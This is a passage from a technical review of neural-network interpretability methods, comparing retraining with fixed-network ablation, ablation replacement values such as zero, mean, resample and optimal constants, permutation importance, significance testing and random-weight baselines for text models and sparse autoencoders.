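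The problem also occurs with real images. Song and colleagues blurred the importance maps from several ranking methods. Blurring can't add any information about the model, but one kind lowered retrained accuracy in 76 of 81 comparisons and another in 74, so the maps appeared to improve. Blurred maps tend to remove whole patches, which destroys more of the picture than removing scattered pixels. On photographs of birds, removing half of each image at random left retrained accuracy at 70.99% when the removed pixels were scattered and 28.15% when they formed a single block.

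Song and colleagues didn't test text, but the same thing could happen there. A list of words of praise and complaint would probably do well in a retrained test on film reviews, even though whoever compiled it never looked at a network. A list of common words might also do well, which is why the missing frequency control matters for Marzban and Crick's result.

The two tests can also differ by a large factor even when both are calculated correctly. Tian (2026), in *Beyond receptive fields*, studied convolutional networks that label each position in a DNA sequence. Some blocks of layers let each output use a longer stretch of the sequence. On simulated genomes, removing these blocks from a trained network lowered accuracy 8.3 times as much as training a new network without them, and on real human genomes the ratio was 16.1.

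The blocks also contained normalisation layers, which gave every position a summary of the whole sequence by averaging over it. Removing the blocks from the trained network cut off part of this summary, but a new network trained without them could get it through the remaining normalisation layers. When Tian used normalisation that worked on each position separately, the two tests gave nearly the same result. An engineer deciding whether to include the blocks needs the smaller figure, from retraining. The larger figure describes what the trained network would lose without them, but not all of that loss is due to the longer stretch of sequence.

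### Retraining as a check on the removal

Retraining can also show whether erasing a feature has really removed the information. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, studied small networks on artificial tasks such as tracking how deeply brackets are nested. Jiang used a probe, a simple classifier trained on a network's internal values, to find a direction that revealed the depth. Jiang then erased that direction and trained a new probe on what was left. The new probe was as accurate as the old one, at 100%, even though the network itself had lost close to a third of its accuracy on the task.

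Suppose a network stores the answer $y$ twice, as $\mathbf{h}=(y,y)$. Erasing the first copy leaves $(0,y)$, from which a new probe can still read the answer. The network's accuracy collapses if its later layers use the first copy and stays the same if they use the second. Jiang concludes that neither result shows whether the network needs information about $y$. A collapse does show, more narrowly, that the network relied on the first copy.

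To test the broader claim, Jiang kept erasing directions until no new linear probe could beat chance, then ran the original network with its weights unchanged. Two larger pretrained models lost 71% and 89% of their accuracy in relative terms, while erasing the same number of random directions reduced it by less than 3%. One of these models had lost only 0.02% when Jiang erased a single direction. The method does not rule out information stored in a form that a linear probe can't detect.

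Donnelly and Roegiest in effect carried out the first step of this procedure for the sentiment neuron. After they deleted the neuron, newly trained classifiers could still detect sentiment, so a fixed-network test that disabled only this neuron would measure reliance on the neuron, not on sentiment information in general.

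## What should replace the feature that is taken out?

A fixed-network test has to replace a removed unit's output with some number, because the later layers still take it as input. Most experimenters use zero. Other replacements are just as easy and can give very different accuracy drops for the same unit in the same network.

### Five replacements

Let $h(x)$ be a unit's value on text $x$, and let $f(x,v)$ be the network's output on $x$ when the experimenter holds the unit at $v$. The intact network's output is $f(x,h(x))$. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) compares five main ways of choosing $v$, the last of which it proposes.

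| Ablation | Value of the unit on text $x$ | Source of the value |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | $0$ | Fixed in advance |
| Mean | $\frac{1}{N}\sum_k h(x_k)$ | The unit's average over $N$ texts |
| Resample | $h(x')$ | Another text $x'$, drawn at random |
| Counterfactual | $h(\pi(x))$ | An edited version $\pi(x)$ of the same text |
| Optimal | $v^*=\arg\min_v \frac{1}{N}\sum_k L\bigl(f(x_k,v),\,f(x_k,h(x_k))\bigr)$ | The constant that disturbs the output least |

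In the last row, $L$ is a loss that grows as the altered output moves away from the intact one.

In the electronics review traced earlier, filter 1 had a pooled score of 5.78. Zero ablation would replace this with 0, mean ablation with the filter's average over many reviews, and resample ablation with its score on some other review, perhaps a complaint about a broken charger. Counterfactual ablation needs an edited version of the same review, such as one with "very badly made" in place of "very well made". Someone has to design such edits for each new task, and a long review may contain a dozen phrases of praise to change.

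In a one-layer text CNN, holding filter $j$ at a constant $v$ is the same as deleting the filter and adding $W_{aj}v$ to the total for each class $a$ on every text. García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo (2024), in *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference*, use the same fact to shrink transformers. Zero ablation of a component is equivalent to deleting it, and mean ablation is equivalent to replacing it with a constant.

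Pooled scores are never negative after ReLU, so setting a filter to zero gives it its lowest possible value. Suppose a filter for praise adds 2 to the score for "positive" relative to "negative" on an average review. Setting it to zero removes that contribution and shifts the network towards "negative" overall. Some of the resulting errors come from this shift, not from losing what the filter detected in each review. Mean ablation avoids the shift by keeping the filter's average contribution.

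### From random forests to activation permutation

Resample ablation descends from a technique that the statistician Leo Breiman introduced in 2001 for random forests, which combine the predictions of many decision trees. To measure the importance of input variable $j$, Breiman shuffled its values among the cases and compared the model's average loss before and after:

$$\nu_j=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k}L\bigl(y_k,f(x_k^{\sigma,j})\bigr)-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k}L\bigl(y_k,f(x_k)\bigr)$$

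Here $\sigma$ is a random permutation of the cases, and $x_k^{\sigma,j}$ is case $k$ with its value of variable $j$ taken from case $\sigma(k)$. If $L$ is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, $100\,\nu_j$ is the accuracy drop in percentage points.

Activation permutation does the same to a unit inside the network, so text $k$ receives the value $h(x_{\sigma(k)})$. Under a random permutation, this value is equally likely to come from any of the $N$ texts in the test set, which makes this resample ablation. Unlike separate draws, a permutation uses every value exactly once, but the average drop is the same.

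The result of a single shuffle depends partly on luck. Fisher and colleagues, whose model reliance formalises Breiman's idea, remove the luck by averaging over every pair of different cases. Applied to a unit, their estimate of the error after switching is

$$\hat e_{\text{switch}}=\frac{1}{N(N-1)}\sum_{k}\sum_{m\neq k}L\bigl(y_k,f(x_k,h(x_m))\bigr)$$

For 5,000 reviews this means about 25 million evaluations. This is manageable for a pooled score in a text CNN, where only the final layer has to run again, but not for a large language model. They also give an alternative that needs less computation, in which they split the cases into two halves and exchange the values between them. This takes one evaluation per case. Breiman shuffled the inputs separately for each tree, but they shuffle the inputs to the whole model, so their version works for any kind of model.

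### Two identical units

The replacements can give different results even in a very small network. One such network has two units, both equal to $x$, which is 0 for half the texts and 1 for the other half. The correct label is "positive" when $x$ is 1. The network outputs "positive" when the sum of the two units exceeds 1, so it is always right.

| Replacement for one unit | Sum when $x=0$ | Sum when $x=1$ | Accuracy drop (points) |
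|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Zero | 0 | 1 | 50 |
| Permutation | 0 or 1 | 1 or 2 | 25 on average |
| Mean (0.5) | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0 |

Replacing one unit with zero keeps the sum from ever exceeding 1, so the network mislabels every positive text. With permutation, a positive text receives a 0 half the time and is then mislabeled. A negative text is labeled correctly whichever value it receives, so a quarter of all texts are mislabeled. With the mean, the sum stays on the correct side of 1 for every text.

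Retraining also gives a drop of zero, as it did for filters A and B. The mean achieves this without changing any weights.

In counterfactual ablation, if the edit turns a positive text into a negative one and vice versa, the unit's new value is $1-x$. The sum is then always 1, and accuracy falls by 50 points. Yet the unit still carries all of its information in reversed form, because $x$ can be recovered exactly from $1-x$.

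The second unit carries all the information in the first, so this network can lose the first unit's information without performing worse. The drops of 50 and 25 points come from the values that replaced the first unit's output.

### Deletion and spoofing

According to Li and Janson, a replacement can do harm through deletion, which removes what the component would have passed on about the current input, or through spoofing, which inserts misleading information. A spoofed value may make the network treat the text as a different one, or it may contradict the other components and put the network in a state it never reached in training. The zero in the two-unit network is a spoof of the second kind, since one unit indicates a negative text while the other indicates a positive one.

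They illustrate the difference with a network that has only two possible inputs and a component that entirely determines the label. If the network lost the component's information and adjusted for its absence, it would give each label a probability of 0.5. Its loss, the negative logarithm of the correct label's probability, would be about 0.69. If it instead received the component's value from the other input, it would give the correct label a probability of 0, and its loss would be infinite.

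Accuracy can hide the difference between a network that is uncertain and guesses and one that receives a randomly drawn value. When the two inputs are equally common, both networks are correct half the time, the second because half the draws come from the right input.

Their remedy for spoofing is to use the constant that does the least damage. It can be shown in a few steps that no replacement chosen independently of the input has a smaller average loss:

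1. For any constant $v$, let $g(v)$ be the average loss over all texts when the unit is held at $v$. By definition, $v^*$ gives $g$ its smallest value.
2. Let $V$ be any replacement that is independent of the text. It may be a constant, such as zero or the mean, or a random value, such as the unit's value on another text.
3. Consider only the occasions on which $V$ equals some particular $v$. Because $V$ is independent of the text, the texts on these occasions are a fair sample of all texts, and the average loss on them is $g(v)$.
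4. The overall average loss is therefore an average of the numbers $g(v)$. Every one of them is at least $g(v^*)$, so their average is too.

The two-unit network illustrates the fourth step, with errors as the loss. Holding the unit at 0 raises the error rate by 50 points, while holding it at 1 leaves the rate unchanged. Permutation mixes the two values equally and raises the rate by 25 points. Any constant above 0 and up to 1 is optimal.

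The proof holds for any loss, including classification errors, as long as the experimenter chooses the constant to minimise that loss. The optimal drop is then no larger than the drop from zero, mean or resample ablation and, like any other fixed-network drop, no smaller than the drop after ideal retraining. The proof doesn't cover counterfactual ablation, because the value taken from an edited text still depends on the original text.

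No general formula gives the best constant. Li and Janson start from the mean and improve it by gradient descent. The mean is the best choice when the rest of the network is linear in the component and the loss is the squared difference between outputs, but it can be a poor one otherwise. An experimenter should choose the constant on different texts from those used to measure the drop, or the measured drop may be too small.

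### How much of a measured drop is spoofing?

In the language model GPT-2 small, most of the measured damage from ablation came from spoofing. Li and Janson ablated each of the model's 144 attention heads and 12 feed-forward blocks on a name-completion task, with prompts such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", which the model should continue with "John". They measured the damage by how far the ablated model's predicted probabilities moved from the intact model's, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

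| Ablation | Average loss over components | Optimal loss as a share of this one, median component |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.0584 | 11.1% |
| Mean | 0.0405 | 33.0% |
| Resample | 0.0559 | 17.7% |
| Counterfactual | 0.0296 | 88.9% |
| Optimal | 0.0035 | 100% |

For the median component, about nine tenths of the loss under zero ablation could have been avoided without giving the model any information about the prompt, as could two thirds of the loss under mean ablation and more than four fifths under resampling. The ranking of components also changed. Optimal ablation ranked them much as counterfactual ablation did, with a correlation of 0.907, compared with 0.828 for resampling and 0.590 for zero ablation.

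The percentages can't be converted into points of accuracy for a sentiment classifier, because the task was name completion and the loss counts every shift in probability, even those too small to change the answer. They still make it unsafe to assume that a drop under zero ablation measures lost information.

Zero isn't always so harmful. Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama (2024), in *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, switched off randomly chosen attention neurons in several models and measured how often each model still predicted the right word or word piece. They also tried "peak" ablation, which sets a neuron to its most common value. These are the accuracies with half the neurons ablated:

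| Replacement | OPT 1.3B (%) | Mistral 7B (%) | RoBERTa Large (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (intact model) | 55.05 | 60.05 | 73.04 |
| Peak | 44.54 | 51.30 | 52.55 |
| Mean | 42.39 | 49.71 | 51.10 |
| Zero | 41.77 | 48.03 | 48.69 |
| Values from random tokens | 27.51 | 26.10 | 24.83 |

The first three replacements gave similar results because most of these neurons have values spread evenly around zero, so zero, the mean and the peak are nearly the same. The pooled scores of a text CNN aren't spread this way, so the choice between zero and the mean should matter more for them.

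The poor result for resampling may not apply to activation permutation. Pochinkov and colleagues took their replacement values from random characters, random tokens or machine-generated text, whereas activation permutation takes them from real test examples. Values from gibberish are probably more disruptive. The ranking of the methods also varied. With 90% of RoBERTa's neurons ablated, zero ablation gave the highest accuracy, at 11.20%, and accuracy under peak ablation fell to 6.37%.

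Conclusions based on comparing components may hold under a different replacement even if the size of each performance drop changes. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) compared the damage from zeroing different sets of components in five language models. They reached the same conclusions when they repeated the experiments with mean ablation. Harm from the zeros themselves would affect both sides of the comparison, so some of it should cancel out.

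### Combinations that never occur

Hooker, Mentch and Zhou (2021), in *Unrestricted permutation forces extrapolation*, object to permutation because shuffling one of two related variables produces combinations that never occur in the data, even though each value is real. Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, give the example of children who are retired. The model has to extrapolate to such cases, and its errors on them may have little to do with how it handles real ones.

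The 2019 version of Hooker, Mentch and Zhou's paper shows how this can inflate a variable's importance. The researchers generated an outcome from $x_1$ plus noise, and a second variable, $x_2$, that was strongly correlated with $x_1$ but had no effect of its own. Random forests learned roughly the right relationship where there was data. Far from the data, such as where $x_1$ was high and $x_2$ was low, some trees based their predictions on $x_1$ and others on $x_2$. Permuting $x_2$ produces such points, so $x_2$ appeared to matter.

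Neural networks failed differently, by making erratic predictions away from their training data. The predictions of 100 small networks trained on the same data disagreed much more there than near the data. Such predictions also raise the apparent importance of a shuffled variable.

A linear model doesn't have this problem. With squared error, the expected permutation importance of variable $j$, summed over the cases, is

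$$2\hat\beta_j^2\sum_i (x_{ij}-\bar x_j)^2$$

where $\hat\beta_j$ is the variable's fitted coefficient and $\bar x_j$ its mean. The formula doesn't involve the other variables, so their correlations with $x_j$ make no difference once the model has been fitted. The class totals of a one-layer text CNN are also linear in its pooled scores, and they won't behave erratically when an unfamiliar combination of scores arrives. The objection has more force for deeper networks, such as the one whose filters Marzban and Crick shuffled.

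Labels can still change arbitrarily, even with a linear layer. In the two-unit network, real texts produce only the sums 0 and 2. Training has no reason to prefer one threshold between them to another, so three networks might have thresholds of 0.4, 1 and 1.6 and give the same label to every real text. Replacing one unit has very different effects on them:

| Threshold | Drop with zero | Drop with the mean | Drop with permutation | Drop with the best constant |
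|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0 | 50 | 25 | 0 |
| 1 | 50 | 0 | 25 | 0 |
| 1.6 | 50 | 50 | 25 | 0 |

If the feature is replaced with zero or its mean, the result depends mostly on where the threshold happens to be. Permuting the feature's values across texts gives a consistent answer in this case, although half of the combinations it creates never occur in real texts.

### Missing words in text classifiers

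In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) make a similar argument about removing words from a classifier's input. They accept that the change to the input causes the drop in a given trained model, since the experimenter changed nothing else. But they object that the model's response to an unfamiliar input depends on things like its random starting weights, while people expect a measure of importance to reflect what the model learned from data. For example, suppose someone trains BERT to classify single words by sentiment and then replaces a word with the mask token. The model never saw a mask while learning the task, so the training data did not determine its answer.

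One experiment tested how much the replacement matters by training BERT and RoBERTa ten times each on SST-2 and on SNLI, then removing the same random words in five ways. Hiding the words from the attention heads or replacing them with the mask token lowered accuracy the least. On SST-2, replacing the words' vectors with zeros lowered BERT's accuracy by up to 10.45 points more than using the mask token. Deleting the words and closing the gap lowered RoBERTa's accuracy by up to 4.72 points more than hiding them.

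The most realistic method often had the lowest accuracy, and was regularly more than 10 points behind the best method. It used a language model to fill the gaps with plausible words and averaged the classifier's predictions over the results. Hase and colleagues use accuracy as a sign of how familiar the altered inputs are to the model, which would make these natural-looking sentences the least familiar. Spoofing is another possible explanation. If the language model puts "dull" where the original had "moving", the classifier may process the sentence correctly and give the label that suits the new word.

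### The price of a fairer replacement

Hase and colleagues propose making altered inputs familiar to the model by adding a second copy of every text during training, with most of its words removed and the label unchanged. In tests with BERT on SNLI, this improved accuracy on altered texts by up to 22.9 points and almost eliminated the differences between replacement methods. It lowered accuracy on ordinary texts by 0.7 points on average across six datasets.

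The larger drawback, as with the masked training described earlier, is that the test now applies to a different model, which may spread its reliance over more words. In a random search for the words whose removal most reduced the model's confidence, the reduction was up to 24 points smaller after this training. It isn't clear how much of that difference arises because the inputs are more familiar. Li and Janson see the same drawback in dropout, although dropout makes zero ablation a fairer test by training the network to treat zero as a sign of missing information.

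Another option leaves the model alone and draws the replacement only from values that are plausible given the other variables. This is conditional permutation. For a linear model, its importance score is

$$2\hat\beta_j^2\sum_i \mathrm{Var}(x_{ij}\mid \mathbf{x}_{i,-j})$$

where the variance is the spread that remains in variable $j$ once all the others are known. The experimenter has to estimate this conditional distribution, which usually requires another model for each variable tested.

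Borgonovo and colleagues offer a practical version. They convert each variable's ranks into normally distributed values, predict each converted variable from the others, and shuffle only the prediction errors. They then add the shuffled errors back to the predictions and convert the results to the original scale. If the converted variables jointly follow a multivariate normal distribution, the new cases follow the same distribution as the real ones. That assumption may not hold for the units of a neural network, many of which are exactly zero on a large share of texts.

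They also propose moving each variable only between the edges of a small interval around its current value. This keeps the altered cases close to real ones, but it measures the effect of small changes rather than the effect of losing the variable's information.

A more basic limitation of conditional permutation is that it cannot detect reliance on a feature that the other features fully determine. In the two-unit network, each unit is completely predictable from the other, so the only plausible replacement for a unit's value is the value it already has, and the drop is zero however the network uses the unit. Li and Janson observe that the other neurons in a layer usually almost determine a neuron's value. Nearly every replacement would then create an impossible combination of values, and a strictly conditional replacement would change almost nothing.

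Whether a drop of zero is a fault depends on what the test is for. Borgonovo and colleagues judge importance measures by how well they identify the variables that generated the data. For that purpose, a method that ignores a model's behaviour on impossible cases is an improvement. But such a method cannot show which of two identical units a particular network uses.

For strongly related variables, the most reliable check that Hooker, Mentch and Zhou know of is to remove or permute them in pairs and then retrain. Grouping related units also helps when the network is kept fixed, though the groups are hard to find. If both units in the two-unit network take their values from the same other text, they still agree, so no impossible combination arises. Accuracy then falls by 50 points on average for all three thresholds. Replacing both units with zeros, means or the best pair of constants also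 lowers accuracy by exactly 50 points, because no information about $x$ remains that could raise or lower it.

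## How large must a drop be, and compared with what?

In the filter-shuffling experiment, the basic model classified 83.19% of about 5,000 film reviews correctly. On another 5,000 reviews it would have scored a little higher or lower. The standard error measures this variation. For an accuracy $p$ on $N$ texts, it is

$$\mathrm{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N}}=\sqrt{\frac{0.8319\times 0.1681}{5000}}\approx 0.0053$$

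or 0.53 percentage points. For the network with its weights shuffled within filters, it is 0.55 points. If the two results were independent, the standard error of their difference would be $\sqrt{0.53^2+0.55^2}\approx 0.76$ points. The measured difference of 1.82 points is about 2.4 times that. Two equally accurate networks would differ by at least this much in about 2% of such comparisons.

By the same calculation, the 4.74-point loss from shuffling across filters is about 6 standard errors and the 10.52-point lead over random weights is about 12, so the choice of test reviews can't explain either difference.

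### Two networks, the same reviews

The two results aren't independent, because both networks classified the same reviews. Some reviews are easy for any network and some are hard for any network, and neither kind helps to separate the two. A paired test uses only the reviews on which one network is right and the other wrong. Let $b$ be the number that only the intact network gets right and $c$ the number that only the altered one gets right. If the networks are equally accurate, each of these reviews is equally likely to favour either one, like a coin toss, so the difference in standard errors is

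$$z=\frac{b-c}{\sqrt{b+c}}$$

This is McNemar's test. The 1.82-point difference is a net 91 reviews, which could come about in many ways:

| Only the basic model right | Only the shuffled network right | Difference in standard errors |
|---|---|---|
| 146 | 55 | 6.4 |
| 446 | 355 | 3.2 |
| 775 | 684 | 2.4 |

The last row is about what we would expect if the two networks' errors were unrelated, so it gives the same answer as the calculation that assumes independence. Their errors probably overlap more than that, which would make the evidence stronger than 2.4 standard errors, but we can't calculate how much stronger from Marzban and Crick's percentages.

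In a fixed-network test, the overlap is usually even larger because most of the network stays the same. If removing a filter changes 20 of 5,000 predicted labels, all from right to wrong, accuracy drops by 0.4 points, which is 4.5 standard errors.

### Other training runs and other shuffles

A paired test compares two particular trained networks, so it can't separate the effect of shuffling from chance differences between their training runs. A number called the seed determines the random starting weights and the random order of the training texts. Changing the seed gives a different network with a different accuracy.

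Suppose accuracy varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. The difference between one basic model and one shuffled model then has a standard error of $0.8\sqrt{2}\approx 1.1$ points from training alone, so a 1.82-point drop is not very convincing, however many reviews the researchers use. With ten runs of each, the standard error falls to 0.36 points.

The shuffle is also a random draw. In *Investigating Transferability in Pretrained Language Models*, Tamkin, Singh and colleagues (2020) put BERT's 12 layers in ten different random orders and trained each scrambled model on three tasks. The orders that did relatively well on one task tended to do well on the others, with rank correlations between 0.72 and 0.83. So some shuffles do more damage than others, and a single shuffle can be unrepresentative no matter how many texts it is tested on. Results from ten shuffles of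 one trained network would still apply only to that network, so a study needs to repeat both the training and the shuffling.

### Hundreds of units

Testing many units produces false positives. If a researcher tests 500 units, none of which matters, and accepts any drop that chance would produce in at most 5% of tests, about 25 units will pass. Even with the 32 filters in Marzban and Crick's first layer, the probability of at least one false positive would be about 81% if the tests were independent.

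The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests. With 500 units, each one then has to reach about 3.9 standard errors instead of 2. This keeps the chance of any false positive below 5%, but it can miss units with small real effects. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure instead limits the expected share of false positives among the units that pass. The researcher sorts the units' $p$-values (the probability of a drop at least that large if the unit made no difference) from smallest to largest, finds the largest $k$ for which

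$$p_{(k)}\le 0.05\,\frac{k}{500}$$

and accepts the first $k$ units.

The largest drop in a long list is likely to be an overestimate. If 500 units have no effect and each unit's drop is measured with a standard error of 0.2 points, the largest measured drop will typically be about 0.6 points. Choosing the units on one set of texts and measuring their drops on another corrects this.

### How well do random features do?

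Even a drop that is certainly real needs a baseline. One useful baseline is a network with untrained features, since a classifier can often do well with those too.

Wieting and Kiela (2019), in *No Training Required*, tested this with sentence encoders, which turn a sentence's word vectors into a single list of numbers. They used three kinds of encoder with random weights. The simplest multiplies each word vector by a random matrix to get 4,096 numbers, then takes the average or maximum over the words. The other two, a random LSTM and a related design called an echo state network, process the words in order. They trained only a logistic regression on the encoders' output, and compared the best random encoder for each task with InferSent, an encoder trained on labelled pairs of sentences.

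| Word vectors | Encoder | SST-2 (%) | MR (%) | CR (%) | TREC (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Random | 73.6 | 69.3 | 75.6 | 83.2 |
| Pretrained | Random | 83.0 | 78.1 | 80.0 | 88.8 |
| Pretrained | Trained (InferSent) | 83.5 | 79.7 | 83.4 | 90.8 |

Over ten tasks, two of them scored by correlation instead of accuracy, the trained encoder beat the random encoder by only 1.7 points on average. Replacing the pretrained word vectors with random ones lowered the average score by 5.4 points, so most of the gain from learning came from the word vectors. On SST-2, the trained encoder's lead of 0.5 points was no larger than the standard deviation of the best random encoder's score over five seeds.

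These results concern usefulness, not reliance, because Wieting and Kiela trained a new logistic regression each time. But the results show that 83% accuracy on SST-2 is not evidence of a well-trained encoder.

A random baseline has to be the right size. Averaging the 300-number word vectors gave 80.0% on SST-2. The random matrix raised this to 81.8% without adding any information about the sentence, because it gave the logistic regression more inputs. The way the weights are drawn can matter even more. The random LSTM scored between 81.0% and 82.9% on SST-2 with five common initialization methods, but 71.9% when its weights came from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. A poor choice of this kind could also have lowered the score of Marzban and Crick's random first layer, which was 67.93%.

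*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) gives the random weights in each matrix the same mean and variance as the trained weights. It also compares randomized models that keep their trained word vectors with ones that don't, which separates the effect of training the word vectors from the effect of training the other weights.

A baseline also no longer counts as untrained if too much of it can learn. *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers* (2024) reports that transformers could learn arithmetic and retrieve memorised associations when only their embedding layers were trained and everything in between was left random. They sometimes did much better than similarly trained recurrent networks.

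### Resetting a layer or redrawing it

One can also replace a single layer of a trained network with random weights and leave the rest fixed. Zhang, Bengio and Singer (2019), in *Are All Layers Created Equal?*, did this to image classifiers in two ways. They either reset the layer to the random weights it had before training (which they call re-initialisation) or drew new random weights from the same distribution (re-randomisation). In a small network for handwritten digits, re-randomising any layer reduced accuracy to chance, but resetting a layer seriously reduced accuracy only when it was the first layer.

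Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Dahlqvist (2026), in *Data-Free Metrics Don't Work*, repeated the test on 100 networks with an average accuracy of 96.8%:

| Layer | Drop after resetting (points) | Drop after re-randomising (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39.9 | 86.9 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 86.7 |
| 3 | 1.9 | 86.6 |
| 4 | 1.4 | 87.4 |
| 5 | 1.7 | 87.0 |
| 6 | 7.0 | 86.8 |

Restoring the fourth layer's initial weights lowers the score by 1.4 points, while drawing new random weights lowers it by 87.4, although neither set contains anything learned from the data. The network clearly uses that layer, but it hardly depends on what the layer learned. The later layers were trained on outputs from a layer that started with the initial weights, and they can still use its outputs when those weights are restored. A new draw arranges the outputs in a way the later layers weren't trained on, much like swapping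 whole filters without moving the next layer's weights to match. A researcher who only re-randomised the layer could easily mistake this mismatch for the loss of learned features.

Re-randomising a layer often does little harm to a language model. Mason-Williams and colleagues re-randomised each layer of GPT-2 and GPT-2 Large ten times and measured how well the models predicted Wikipedia text. For many layers the effect was negligible. This is probably because transformers have skip connections, which carry information past each layer, so re-randomising a layer corrupts only what that layer adds. Zhang and colleagues suggest the same explanation for image networks with skip connections.

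The effect of a change also depends on which layer is changed. *Weight Clustering Reveals the Importance of Relative Rank in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a test on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model whose weights had first been grouped into clusters that share a value. Randomizing the cluster values in layer 1 raised perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better, from 9.08 to 2,260. Doing the same in layer 10 raised it only to 9.76. Because the weights stayed in their clusters, this is a milder change than redrawing each weight separately.

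The closest counterpart for text classification is a test that retrains the model. Tamkin and colleagues replaced the weights of three neighbouring BERT layers at a time with random ones, then trained the whole model on 5,000 examples of a task. Performance on SST-2 fell most when the middle layers were random, while nearly all the drop on QNLI came from randomizing the first four layers. With more training examples, the pretrained early layers generally mattered more and the later ones less, perhaps because the model could learn a substitute for the later layers. Reports of a drop after retraining should therefore state the number of training examples.

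Tamkin and colleagues scrambled the order of BERT's pretrained layers and compared the result with both the intact model and a model that started with random layers. After training, the scrambled model was, on average, not much better than the random one. Without the random model, they could not have told whether the scrambled layers still helped.

### Sparse autoencoders with random parts

Many recent ablation studies remove features found by a sparse autoencoder (SAE), an added network that rewrites a model's internal values as a longer list of features, few of them active at once. It approximates a list of internal values $\mathbf{x}$ as

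$$\hat{\mathbf{x}}=\mathbf{b}+\sum_k z_k\,\mathbf{d}_k$$

The encoder computes how active each feature is, $z_k$, and the decoder holds the direction $\mathbf{d}_k$ that the feature adds. Training adjusts both.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, asked how well an SAE does when part of it can't learn. They trained SAEs with 73,728 features on the middle layer of Gemma 2, a language model with 2 billion parameters. In one baseline they fixed the decoder's directions at random values, and in another they did the same with the encoder's weights. In a milder version, the decoder's directions could move, but only slightly from their random starting points. These are averages over three seeds for one SAE design:

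| SAE | Variance explained | Accuracy from one feature | Editing score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Decoder close to random | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Decoder random | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Encoder random | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

"Variance explained" is the share of variation in the internal values that the SAE reproduces. The next column comes from training a classifier on the feature that best separates two classes, such as positive and negative reviews. The editing score measures whether changing features can alter one fact in the model's output, such as the country Paris is in, without altering others.

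Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the baselines match trained SAEs, and so these measures can't show that an SAE has learned meaningful features. Their conclusion about the measures is sound, but "match" is too strong. No single baseline in the table comes close on all three measures. The trained SAEs were also significantly better in all 30 comparisons of variance explained, 21 of 30 for accuracy from one feature and 20 of 30 for editing. At the 5% level, chance would produce about 1.5 significant results in each set of 30. With only three seeds, the remaining comparisons are weak evidence of no difference.

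The baseline with the best editing score is also the least random. Its encoder trains freely, and each decoder direction can turn by up to 37 degrees. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that there is still practically no chance that any of its directions will line up with a particular feature of the model. This SAE may still do well by combining many slightly adjusted directions.

Among 73,728 random features, some will separate positive from negative reviews fairly well by luck, which partly explains the high accuracy from one random feature. Testing hundreds of units creates the same problem on a smaller scale. A researcher who finds a "sentiment feature" in a trained SAE should therefore run the same search in a random one. The trained SAE's lead over the best baseline grew from 0.029 to 0.052 when the classifier could use five features instead of one.

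### Copies whose result is known in advance

A random baseline shows whether a high score is meaningful, but the test itself may also be faulty. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, checked for this by running the test on altered copies of SAEs for which the correct result was already known.

Li's experiments used image encoders. They asked whether removing a feature from one SAE has the same effect as removing the most similar feature from another SAE, trained with a different seed. If the removals change the encoder's output by $\boldsymbol\delta$ and $\boldsymbol\delta'$, the error is

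$$\epsilon=\frac{\sum\lVert\boldsymbol\delta'-\boldsymbol\delta\rVert^2}{\sum\lVert\boldsymbol\delta\rVert^2}$$

summed over the test images. A pair passes if the error is at most 0.25.

Li tested two kinds of copy. The first, which should always pass, puts the features in a new order, divides each direction $\mathbf{d}_k$ by a positive number and multiplies the encoder weights and bias that produce $z_k$ by the same number. The product $z_k\mathbf{d}_k$ stays the same, so each feature does what it did before. The second, which should fail, keeps every direction but shuffles the encoder weights among the features, so that a feature adds its usual direction in response to the wrong parts of an image. All 640 rescaled pairs passed and none of the 640 shuffled pairs did. A test that compared only directions would have given the shuffled copies a perfect score.

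In the real comparisons, between 12% and 70% of pairs passed, depending on the encoder, the layer and the number of features. None of the 3,200 pairs in each setting passed when the second SAE had random directions. When Li kept the trained SAEs but paired their features at random, none of 4,608 pairs passed. Although 12% is a low rate, chance can't explain it given these controls.

The same checks would be easy to run on a text CNN. Reordering the filters together with the final layer's columns must leave every label unchanged, so any drop means the code has a mistake. Sending every filter's score to the wrong column should produce a large drop, and if it doesn't, the test may not be changing the network.

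### Does the removal harm other tasks too?

Removing a component can hurt performance on a task because the component is specific to that task or because every task depends on it. Li and Subramani distinguished between these explanations in five language models and six tasks, including addition, logic problems and science questions. For each task, they found the components that mattered most on individual examples and kept those that recurred in at least half of the examples. They chose components using 1,000 examples and measured accuracy on 200 others.

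They first compared each set with a random set containing the same number of components of each type. Matching the types matters because a feed-forward block does much more than a single attention head. In one Llama model, feed-forward blocks were about 4% of the components but up to 41% of a task's set, so a random set matched only in total number would have contained mostly attention heads and done too little damage. Matching can be difficult, though. The two Gemma models have only 26 feed-forward blocks each, so a task's set that used 20 of them would leave only six for the random set.

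For most tasks, removing the chosen set did more harm than removing the random one. Li and Subramani then removed the sets chosen for other tasks. If $\Delta_A^B$ is the accuracy drop on task $A$ after removing the set chosen for task $B$, the specificity gap with six tasks is

$$\Delta_A^A-\frac{1}{5}\sum_{B\neq A}\Delta_A^B$$

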